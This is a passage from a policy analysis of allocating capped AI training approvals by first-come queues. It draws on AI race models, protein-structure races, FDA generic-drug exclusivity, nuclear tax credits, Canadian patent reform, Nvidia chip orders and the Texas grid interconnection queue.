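The example so far assumes that an accident costs only the developer that caused it, but a really bad accident would hurt its rivals as well. Suppose it costs each of the two developers L, whoever causes it. Haste is then the better choice against a careful rival only while L is below about $167 billion, but it is the better choice against a hasty rival at any L, because the rival's run would be dangerous anyway and haste at least gives the developer an even chance of the slot. If L is $200 billion, two hasty developers each expect to lose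 $5 billion. Both continue because a developer that held back while the other went ahead would expect to lose $10 billion.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

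### More applicants

With N developers and one slot, a careful applicant among careful rivals wins only one time in N. Haste then pays when

V(1 − 1/N) > (r_b − r_f/N)L.

With four developers, the threshold for L rises from $125 billion to about $167 billion, and it approaches $200 billion as the number of developers grows. A developer with many rivals gives up little by abandoning care, because it would probably have lost anyway.

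The best-known formal model of an AI race also finds, for the most part, that numbers add to the danger. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses

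s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

When μ (the importance of skill) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe but only reduces the risk from five teams to 60%. A higher μ also makes the teams safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill than it did before and less on skimping on safety. A queue for training approvals would probably behave like a race with a low μ, since among developers of similar ability, who files first may depend largely on how long their safety work takes.

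*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint improves its chance of winning, but the loosest choice sets the risk of a catastrophe for all of them. If the players fear the catastrophe more than they value winning, the contest is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join.

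The two results differ because the contests reward haste differently. In Polborn's model, a player who loosens restraint slightly improves its odds only slightly, and with many players that gain is too small to be worth much risk. In a queue, an applicant who files a day before its rivals beats all of them, however many there are. In the later AGI model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms again mean more danger, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. So nobody can say in general whether fewer developers would be safer, though in a plain queue, having more applicants gives each one more reason to hurry.

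Polborn also finds that how much restraint a group can maintain depends only on its most reckless member. This carries over quite well to queues, where a single applicant willing to file a bare application can make careful developers hurry, even if they all dislike the race.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. When two teams with μ and e equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team can see how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the other team is close.

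This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that secrecy is the problem, but firms in their model can watch each other for years and speed up when a rival does. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, which is closer to filing for a single slot. Publishing a list of developers that are about to file could therefore make the leaders cut their safety work to the minimum that keeps them ahead. It could also reassure a developer whose rivals are far behind, so the effect will depend on how close the race is.

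### How far a race can go

The risk in the two-developer example stops at 5% only because nobody can file with less than bare preparation. If the developers could prepare even less, each would keep undercutting the other until winning was worth nothing. With L at $50 billion, that happens at a 20% risk of an accident, when the winner's expected cost equals the slot's $10 billion value. The expected cost to society would then be $20 billion.

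Economists call this rent dissipation. People compete for something valuable until the competition has used up its value. Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) is the classic account of how this affects timing. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* adapts Barzel's model to a plot of unclaimed land in the American West.

A farmer's labour and equipment would earn 200 a year on an eastern farm. On a western plot, they would earn an amount that rises by 10 every year and reaches 200 in some future year. The farmer should stay in the East until that year. But if the first person to settle the plot owns it for ever, someone will settle it a year early, accepting a loss of 10 to secure all the later gains. Someone else will then go two years early, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, the plot's future surplus is worth 1,100 in the year its earnings reach 200. The losses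 from settling ten years early, with interest, also come to 1,100, so competition brings the first settler ten years too soon and the whole benefit of the land disappears.

That settler bears the loss from rushing, through ten years of poor returns, while an AI developer that rushes passes part of the loss on to the public. A filing race can therefore destroy more value than the slot is worth.

Barzel's result depends on the competitors being equally good at racing. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, make the same point about land that anyone may use. The land's value is completely dissipated only in the limiting case where users are identical; otherwise, users with lower costs keep some of it. Lueck (1995) argues that, where first possession could cause a race, courts and legislators tend to award ownership at the stage when claimants differ most. A claimant who is far ahead has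 no reason to go faster than it takes to beat the runner-up.

The value of coming second matters too. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study when firms adopt an invention. With two firms, the threat of being beaten removes the advantage of leading, so the leader and the follower end up equally well off. In a queue for one slot the follower gets nothing, so by the same logic the winner would end up with nothing too. However, Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms can wait and adopt late if moving first brings only a small gain.

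### Evidence from simulations and experiments

AI developers already compete to release better models, and a filing queue would add a second race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing to be first from the effect of each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering for AI research and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set in their joint interest, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

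If the companies stopped gaining from being first, more than 90% of that difference in risk would disappear. That share depends on which of the two effects Gan removes first, and it averages 65% over both orders. Safety spending helps less while the race continues. Making every company put a quarter of its compute into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that the companies spend half their compute on research. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, competition explains 44% of the difference on average. Even so, the model gives officials a reason to be careful about creating a new reward for being first.

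People in a laboratory game also responded to competition, perhaps more than to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The winner could lose everything, and the chance of that rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

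The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A person's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm the patterns.

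The game's payoffs, listed in full in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose safely tie and earn 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright and, even when the maximum risk is 90%, has only a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected score of about 99. A small step ahead carries little risk and wins the whole prize, as it does in a filing queue, so raising the penalty for extreme recklessness does little to discourage it.

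Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game in groups of up to five and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. This is probably weak evidence about real developers, because some of the models could not keep track of the race even though they could recite the rules.

### The four developers in a queue

In the four-developer example, C can file a bare application after one month, A after two, B after four and D after five. Under first-come, first-served, C and A get the two slots. Their runs are worth $16 billion and carry 6 + 5 = 11 risk points, so the net benefit is $5 billion. The best pair, A and D after full preparation, would have a net benefit of $14 billion.

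Most of the shortfall comes from haste. If all four developers prepared fully, C would file after six months and A after seven, both ahead of the others, and the net benefit would be $12 billion. But B could then take a slot by filing bare at four months, and D could do so at five. To prevent this, A and C file bare as well. B and D win no slots, but the threat of their early applications costs society $7 billion. The other $2 billion is lost because C gets a slot instead of D.

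If A and C could stop preparing at any point and knew how fast B was, they could wait until just before month four to file. If each developer's risk falls steadily between bare and full preparation, A's risk would be down to 3.8 points by then and C's to 3.6, for a net benefit of about $8.6 billion. In practice they would have to guess B's date, and Haddock points out that a cautious claimant who is unsure what others know will move earlier still.

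A floor of 2 risk points would bring the net benefit back to $12 billion, if officials could measure risk that precisely.

### When nobody needs to hurry

There is no race if everyone who qualifies can have a slot, but getting close to that point may help very little. With three slots in the example, each of the four developers still risks being left out, and C, A and B win after minimal preparation. The net benefit is $6 billion, only $1 billion more than with two slots. Adding a fourth slot ends the race and restores the $22 billion available without a cap.

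Opening new slots often also helps, because a developer that misses one can get the next. In the two-developer case with L at $50 billion, suppose the loser is sure of the next slot and can use the wait to finish preparing. A developer then does best by taking care against a careful rival if the wait costs less than $3 billion, and against any rival if it costs less than $1.5 billion. If each month of delay costs $0.5 billion, officials would have to open a slot at least every six months to meet the first condition and at least every three months to meet the second. The effect would be weaker if new applicants might take the next slot.

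Developers also have no reason to skimp if their place in the queue depends on something they cannot speed up. Officials could, for instance, rank them by the date their data centres first drew power, provided they announced the rule only after those dates had passed. This would work only once, because developers who expected officials to use the same ranking again would hurry to connect their next data centre.

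A lead over rivals can also prevent a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, finds that a firm with even a tiny head start can make its rivals give up, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. Bare applications allow leapfrogging, since a developer months behind on safety work can still file first. A leader is secure only if it can finish full preparation before anyone else can file.

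### The case for queues

Governments and companies still use queues often, for good reasons. Officials need only record when each application arrived and check that it is complete. They don't have to value the slot or compare developers' safety plans, which they may do badly. Developers can see their place in line and decide when to order chips or sign a power contract. Officials also have little room to favour a friend because filing dates are hard to dispute, though they have some discretion in deciding which applications are complete.

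Queues also reward people who invest early. In *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, Leonard and Libecap defend the first-come rules that 18 western American states use for river water. Those rules encouraged settlers to search for good sites, and claimants had to describe only their own diversions, not the whole river. They conclude that the system was efficient and fair compared with the feasible alternatives.

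The argument about searching doesn't apply to training approvals. Haddock accepts a limited form of first possession for inventions and other things that nobody can describe until someone finds them, but considers it wasteful for anything a government can define in advance. A government creates a training slot and decides what it permits, so there is nothing to discover. Early investment in safety research or secure data centres would still be welcome, but allocating slots by filing date rewards that work only if it makes a developer ready sooner, and rewards skipping it at least as much.

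A better argument for queues is that they require officials to know less. If officials cannot tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, a more elaborate rule may cost a great deal without helping them choose better. Queues therefore suit permissions too minor to be worth a race. Given the risks and accident costs in the two-developer case, nobody would file without safety precautions for a slot worth less than $2.5 billion, because the expected cost of an accident would exceed the slot's value.

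## What races to file did to quality in other fields

Scientists, drug makers and power companies have all competed for prizes that depended on a date. Their behaviour helps to show whether applicants racing for training approvals would hurry, and whether hurried work would be worse. Applicants in these fields clearly did hurry. The evidence on quality is good for one branch of biology and thin elsewhere, partly because regulators usually checked hurried applications before anyone could act on them.

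### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers and other researchers use. A laboratory usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more rounds of fitting give a more accurate model, but both take time, and the first laboratory to publish gets most of the credit.

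The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied what this does to the work. In their model, a scientist who has started a project chooses how long to spend on it, m, to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b],

where P is the project's potential, Q(m) the quality of the finished work, r the discount rate, π the chance of finishing first, and a and b the shares of credit for coming first and second. Extra time raises Q but lowers π. Scientists therefore stop sooner if a rival is likely to exist, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if a is much larger than b.

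P multiplies the whole expression, so a scientist who works carelessly loses the same fraction of the reward however important the protein is. A more important protein therefore makes a scientist hurry only by attracting rivals. For an AI developer in a queue, however, a slot is worth just as much after minimal preparation as after full preparation, and haste hurts the developer only if there is an accident. A more valuable slot can therefore make the developer hurry even when it has no more rivals than before.

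Hill and Stein tested the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds nearly every published structure. They used 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before, and measured the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit of the finished structure. They measured quality by combining three scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the structure predicts data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's building blocks sit at unrealistic angles. Scientists cannot inflate their own scores because the archive calculates or checks all three.

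Competition is harder to measure. Hill and Stein count a race when a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. This happened to about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories. But a scientist may rush for fear of a rival who doesn't exist, so most of the analysis compares proteins by their potential. Hill and Stein used facts available in advance, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other papers would cite each structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

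The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists also finished them sooner and did them worse:

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High potential against low potential | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern at less competitive groups | More than 4 months faster | 0.4 lower |
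| Proteins in a race against other proteins | About 5 months faster | No clear difference |
| Human proteins against others, if competition explains the gap | About 2 months faster | 0.2 lower |

The quality gap does not appear to arise only because important proteins are harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many protein shapes as possible. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths at ordinary laboratories, so they have less reason to care about coming first. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality would fall as much for important proteins at these groups as at ordinary laboratories, but it fell much less. The groups also spent longer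 on important proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them.

The figure of 0.4 in the table comes from that comparison and is probably the best estimate in the paper. The structural-genomics groups still did somewhat worse work on important proteins, either because those proteins are harder or because the groups feel some competition too. If competition is the reason, 0.4 is too low.

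The third row of the table does not fit the theory well, because scientists who were in a race finished five months sooner but their work was not measurably worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise in the measure, which puts a scientist who feared a rival but never met one in the group without a race. That is reasonable, but it leaves the case against racing resting on comparisons between kinds of protein rather than on the races themselves. The human proteins in the last row give that case a little support. They are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, perhaps because of their medical uses, and are if anything slightly simpler than other proteins. The estimate based on them is still valid only if nothing except competition lowers their quality.

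Hill and Stein avoided some of these problems by varying competition at random in a survey. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and told some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Among the 309 who completed the survey, the first group expected to take 17 months and the second 11 months. The second group also planned fewer checks, but only 3.4% fewer on a combined index and 5% to 10% fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey, with 8,237 replies from several sciences, gave similar results in most fields.

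Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted for the larger survey replied, and their answers were all hypothetical. The answers also suggest that a lot of haste is harmless. A scientist who finishes a project in a third less time and drops hardly any checks may just be putting other work aside. AI developers could do the same to some extent by moving staff onto an application, though some safety tests take a fixed time however many people work on them.

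### The cost of putting it right

Other scientists often solve the structures of important proteins again, which eventually recovers about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. However, the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average, and a better structure usually needs a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the price of a structure and which repeats they count. An accident during a training run might leave no chance to redo the work.

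The prize that drove these races was fairly modest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein found that projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. In a queue for a fixed number of slots, by contrast, the developer that just misses out gets nothing until another slot opens.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom that prevented these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish without competing. The uncertain part of the work was over by then, so a second team would have added little. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein suggest that a formal version of it might work in fields where most of the uncertainty comes early.

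Officials could copy this by reserving a slot for a developer when it files a bare application, but not letting it train until it has fully prepared. In the four-developer example, C and A would still get the slots, but the net benefit would be $12 billion instead of $5 billion. This works only if officials can tell when preparation is complete. Developers would also race to reserve slots, perhaps for runs they had barely planned.

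Some journals have tried to make being first matter less by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result. The equivalent for training approvals is to open new slots often.

### Generic drugs and the queue on the pavement

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic drug, a cheaper copy of an existing medicine, applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If patents still cover the original, the company can argue that they are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. Congress wanted to encourage such challenges, so a 1984 law promised the first challenger 180 days in which the FDA could not approve a later challenger's copy (Lietzan and Post, 2016, *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity*). The delay is valuable to the first challenger because prices fall as more copies reach the market.

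At first this caused little racing. The FDA interpreted the law to mean that, to qualify, a company had to be sued by the patent holder and win, and only three applicants did so between 1984 and 1998. After court decisions in 1998, filing first was enough. More than 60 generic drug applications (ANDAs) had earned the exclusive period by summer 2003, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

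Companies responded by sending people to wait outside an FDA building. Some queued for a day and others camped there for more than three weeks. The property's owners eventually banned the queues over concerns about safety and liability. A place in the queue did not always settle who had filed first, and the FDA wanted to avoid disputes that depended on video evidence.

In July 2003 the FDA decided that everyone who filed on the first day would count as first. Those companies share the exclusive period, which starts for all of them when one begins selling or when a court rules against the patent. A company approved later gets only the remaining days. The FDA preferred this to a lottery, and saw no public-health reason to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another. Congress wrote the same-day rule into law that December and added ways to lose the exclusive period, such as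 failing to get tentative approval within 30 months, with some exceptions.

To count as first, an application has to be "substantially complete", which in the later law means that it contains the required information and looks complete enough for the FDA to begin a full review. This stops a company from reserving its place with an almost empty file. The FDA judges the drug itself afterwards, and approves each first applicant's drug only when that drug is ready. Filing early could win a company six months of high profits, but the drug still had to pass review, so there is little reason to think that the camping made medicines worse.

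The timing of many of these races also limited the harm. For some new medicines, the law bars challenges until four years after approval, so every company knows the opening date well in advance. They can all finish their studies and still file on the same morning. The risk of rushed work was greater when a new patent appeared after companies had already applied. The owner had 30 days to report the patent to the FDA, and challengers prepared to file as soon as the owner reported it.

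A one-day window like the FDA's ends a race to file minutes before a rival. It would not help in the four-developer example, where C can file a bare application a month before A and four months before D. Officials would have to announce an opening date far enough ahead for careful developers to meet it, or keep the window open for several months.

### A deadline for nuclear reactors

In 2005 Congress created a tax credit for electricity from new nuclear reactors, worth 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a reactor's first eight years. It limited the credit to 6,000 megawatts of capacity nationwide and to $125 million a year for each 1,000 megawatts. A fully covered 1,000-megawatt reactor could receive up to $1 billion over the eight years.

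The IRS's *Notice 2006-40* (2006) set the rules for sharing out the 6,000 megawatts. A company had to apply for a reactor licence by the end of 2008, or later if the applications by then added up to less than 6,000 megawatts. It also had to start construction before 2014 and show that the reactor could be running before 2021. If too many reactors qualified, they would split the credit in proportion to their size. Filing in 2007 therefore gave a company no advantage over filing in December 2008, but a company that missed the deadline could get nothing.

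Power companies had not applied to build a commercial reactor for more than three decades. *Status of Potential New Commercial Nuclear Reactors in the United States* (2009) dates the first new application to July 2007. *Expected New Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2011) lists five applications in 2007, eleven in 2008 and only one in 2009. Holt's *Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010) records that companies had applied for 26 reactors by May 2010. Even at 1,000 megawatts each, those reactors would have had more than four times the capacity that the credit covered.

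The deadline was probably not the only cause, since the same law offered loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays, and gas prices were high. But the subsidies clearly mattered. NRG Energy's chief executive, David Crane, called them "the whole reason we started down this path" after the company filed, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Power Primed for Comeback*.

Companies finished just two of the 26 reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered commercial service in 2023 and 2024. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, abandoned them during construction in 2017. The Department of Energy's *Licensing Actions New Reactors* lists eight withdrawn applications and two suspended ones, and several companies that got licences never built anything.

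The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2018) attributes the stalled projects mostly to cheaper natural gas and doubts about future limits on carbon dioxide, which would have hurt well-prepared projects too. But at least one application looks premature. Dominion applied in November 2007 to build one type of reactor at North Anna in Virginia and had switched to a Mitsubishi design by 2010. In 2017 it received a licence for its original choice, according to a status table from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

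The rush did not force anyone to accept a less safe reactor. The regulator could issue any number of licences and take as long as it needed. It spent almost four years on Vogtle and nine on the Lee plant in South Carolina, which nobody has built. The main drawback of a filing deadline was therefore that reviewers spent years on projects that companies were not firmly committed to completing. Companies had good reason to apply anyway, because an application preserved their claim to the credit while they decided whether to build.

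The filing deadline also turned out to be unnecessary. The IRS's *Credit for Production from Advanced Nuclear Facilities* (2013) replaced the earlier notice, dropping the 2008 filing date as a condition but keeping the construction deadline. Only the Georgia and South Carolina reactors met the construction deadline, and their combined capacity was below the 6,000 megawatts available. In 2018 Congress let reactors finished after 2020 use the credit, which the delayed Georgia project needed.

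A cap on training approvals could produce the same kind of rush. Developers unsure whether they would want a slot would apply to keep the option open, and reviewers would have to assess plans for runs that might never happen. A deposit, or a rule that unused slots expire quickly, would discourage this. A proportional split is less useful, because half an approval may have much less than half the value of a full one.

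### Reviewers in a hurry

Deadlines can also make officials hurry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on most new drugs within a fixed time. The target for an ordinary application was twelve months at first and later ten, and the target for an urgent one was six.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. It reported that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later severe safety warning were also higher for these drugs.

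FDA staff disputed the finding and some of the data behind it. The researchers revised their figures but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved just before them had more safety problems later.

The link is credible but not certain. Reviewers may decide the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case those drugs would have caused more trouble on any timetable. Even so, the studies are a reason not to rely on a short official review alone to catch the problems in rushed applications. Drug reviewers had results from trials on patients, whereas someone reviewing a training application would have only a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and perhaps just a few weeks to assess it if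 several developers filed together.

This matters for the choice of allocation rule because a race tends to bring applications in bunches. Eleven of the 17 reactor applications arrived in one year, and generic-drug companies filed on the same morning. A regulator with a firm deadline then has to review each application faster. If it has no deadline, developers wait longer, but no application is approved merely because the reviewers ran out of time.

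### Canada's patent reform

Canada's 1989 patent reform is the nearest thing to a national experiment with a race to file. When two people claimed the same invention, Canada had given the patent to whoever invented it first, but from October 1989 it gave the patent to whoever filed first. If filing races do much damage, we would expect Canadian inventors to have started filing sooner and less carefully after the change.

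Studies of the reform found smaller effects than that story suggests. Lo and Sutthiphisal (2009), in *Does It Matter Who Has the Right to Patent*, found no effect on overall patenting and no increase in Canadian research and development. They found a small harmful effect on industries that mainly served the domestic market, and a shift in patent ownership from independent inventors and small businesses to large companies. Abrams and Wagner (2013), in *Poisoning the Next Apple?*, also found that individual inventors received a smaller share of Canadian patents after the change.

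These results are evidence against the idea that any reward for filing first causes a rush to file. They are weaker evidence about quality, because patent counts do not show how well inventors had developed their ideas. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, published a review of Hill and Stein's work that notes how hard it has been to measure whether competition for patents lowers quality.

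The reform may also have changed little because most other countries already gave patents to the first to file, so a Canadian who wanted protection in Europe or Japan had to hurry anyway. In addition, two inventors seldom apply for the same thing at the same time, whereas every developer that wants a slot under a cap competes for the same few.

The change in who received patents may be the more useful lesson. A large company can file at short notice because it already has lawyers, while a lone inventor has to find one first. A queue for training approvals would similarly favour developers with staff dedicated to preparing applications, whether or not their models were safer.

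### How far the evidence applies to training approvals

Hill and Stein expect their results to hold in other fields where people agree in advance on which prizes are valuable, losing carries a real penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. Training approvals meet the first two conditions more fully than protein structures do. Every frontier developer would know what a slot was worth, and missing one would set it back far more than losing a fifth of a paper's citations sets back a scientist.

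Having few applicants would not prevent a race. Protein races often involve only two teams, and most scientists who rush probably have no rival at all. Frontier developers know who their rivals are and roughly when each will want its next run, so they would have a clearer reason to hurry, at least when the race is close.

Races do more harm when quality is hard to measure. The Protein Data Bank publishes objective scores for every structure, and scientists still sacrificed quality for speed because credit depended so much on being first. Officials have no comparable score for the risk of a training run, so a developer that did its safety work badly could look much the same to them as one that did it well.

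The drug and reactor cases are reassuring mainly because a company that filed early still had to satisfy a regulator with established tests before anyone took the drug or switched on the reactor. A training approval would need a similar review between the filing and the run, but the tests for it are much less developed. If officials gave out slots by filing date and checked only that applications were complete, they would be copying the queue for generic drugs without the review that made it tolerable.

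The most doubtful condition is that extra time makes a run safer. Some safety work, such as testing for known weaknesses or securing a data centre against theft, gets better with steady effort, as a protein model does. Other safety problems may need a research discovery, in which case a few more months of preparation by one developer might achieve very little. The four-developer example assumes that full preparation removes two to four risk points from each run, but nobody has measured the real figure.

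## Queues for chips and power, and how to repair them

Much of the world's frontier compute is already allocated by queue. Nvidia says it fills chip orders largely by date, and data centres in Texas wait in line for power. Both queues show how applicants behave when a place in line is valuable, and Texas is trying out most of the repairs that a government could make to a queue for training approvals. However, neither queue rations permission to train, and no developer gets its chips sooner by skipping a safety test.

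### Nvidia's order book

In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive how the company shares out chips when it has too few. Huang said Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. Customers must then place an order to secure chips. Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out", but may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready. Huang said the company never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted price even if demand soars, so that customers can depend on it.

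That policy helps explain why there is a queue. If Nvidia raised its prices until orders matched supply, nobody would have to wait, but some of today's buyers would go without.

Outsiders cannot check Huang's account, because Nvidia does not publish its order book. Patel suggested that the company deliberately gives some scarce chips to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. Huang denied it, but said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion more. A company needs money to place an order, so by funding companies Nvidia can influence who joins the queue without changing anyone's position in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls Huang an unreliable narrator with an agenda, which is a reason to treat Huang's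 account with caution but isn't evidence that Nvidia breaks its own rule.

Some developers get their chips outside this queue. Huang said that Google and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic early on, and that Anthropic used their chips in return. Nvidia was not ready to invest on that scale then, which Huang now regrets.

Customers who distrust a queue can make the shortage look worse than it is. During an earlier shortage, Fortune (2024) noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, needed buyers to believe the company had no favourites, because otherwise they might order more chips than they needed. When buyers over-order, the supplier cannot tell how much of the demand is real.

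An order queue affects safety mainly through timing. A developer that has paid for thousands of chips loses money every week they sit idle, so a delivery date can pressure its safety team much as a filing date would. Nvidia checks whether the data centre is ready but has no reason to check whether the developer has finished its safety work.

### A quota for each country

The United States nearly created its own queue for chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Close allies were exempt, and China already faced much stricter controls. Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" until the end of 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works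 on, so officials can add up different kinds of chip. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, counts for about 15,800 units, so each quota equalled about 50,000 H100s.

Officials would grant licences by default until the country's quota ran out. If they decided applications in order of arrival, the quota would work as a queue. Suppose one company applies to import 40,000 chips and another in the same country later applies for 20,000. The first gets all 40,000, which leaves only 10,000 for the second. A single project could use up the whole quota, since xAI put about 100,000 H100s into one data centre in Memphis in 2024. Companies would therefore have a reason to apply before they had land or power, and a rival that spent those months securing its site against theft might find no quota left.

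The rule exempted small orders, up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, from the quota and let companies that met stricter security standards apply for a separate allowance. A similar allowance is a good idea for training approvals too, because it lets an applicant improve its position by being more secure instead of quicker.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Nobody knows whether applicants would have raced.

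### How the Texas queue filled up

The queue for power in Texas has grown much faster than anyone could build power lines. In late 2024, large users were asking to connect about 63 gigawatts (GW) of demand to the state's main grid. By June 2026 the figure was about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (2026) by Pablo Vegas, who runs the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The grid's record peak demand was then 85.5 GW. The record has since risen to 91.1 GW, set on 22 July (EIA, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026).

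The queue to connect to the Texas grid implies a fivefold rise in electricity use that is not about to happen. Joining took little more than an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), so speculators signed up without the money or permits to build anything. Serious companies also had reason to apply early, perhaps at several sites, and decide later where to build. Because a place in the queue cost almost nothing and could become very valuable, even a small chance of using it justified applying.

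Utilities made this worse by studying projects one at a time to work out what new lines each would need. Two data centres in the same area may depend on the same line, so a new request could invalidate the study of a project further along. ERCOT (2026) says this led to costly repeat studies and delays. Longer delays gave developers more reason to apply before their projects were ready, and each early application could trigger more repeat studies. The system suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to KSAT's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas’ grid* (2026).

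Speculative requests also misled grid planners. Texas Public Radio reports that ERCOT's April forecast put peak demand in 2032 at about 368 GW, more than four times the record, and that ERCOT itself said the number was wrong. Likewise, a government whose queue for training approvals was cheap to join could not tell from the number of applications how many reviewers to hire or how tight its cap was.

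The technical reason for repeat studies mostly does not apply to training approvals, because one developer's training plan rarely changes the safety review of another's, unless officials worry about the combined danger of several runs at once. Developers still have an incentive to apply early.

### Batch Zero, step by step

In June 2026 Texas adopted a new process that studies large projects together. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero and says it is the first American grid operator to connect large users this way. The plan had these steps:

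1. By 10 July, each project needed an earlier engineering study that qualified and a computer model of how its equipment would affect the grid.
2. By 24 July, the local utility had to send ERCOT the rest of the file and confirm that the project had posted its financial security.
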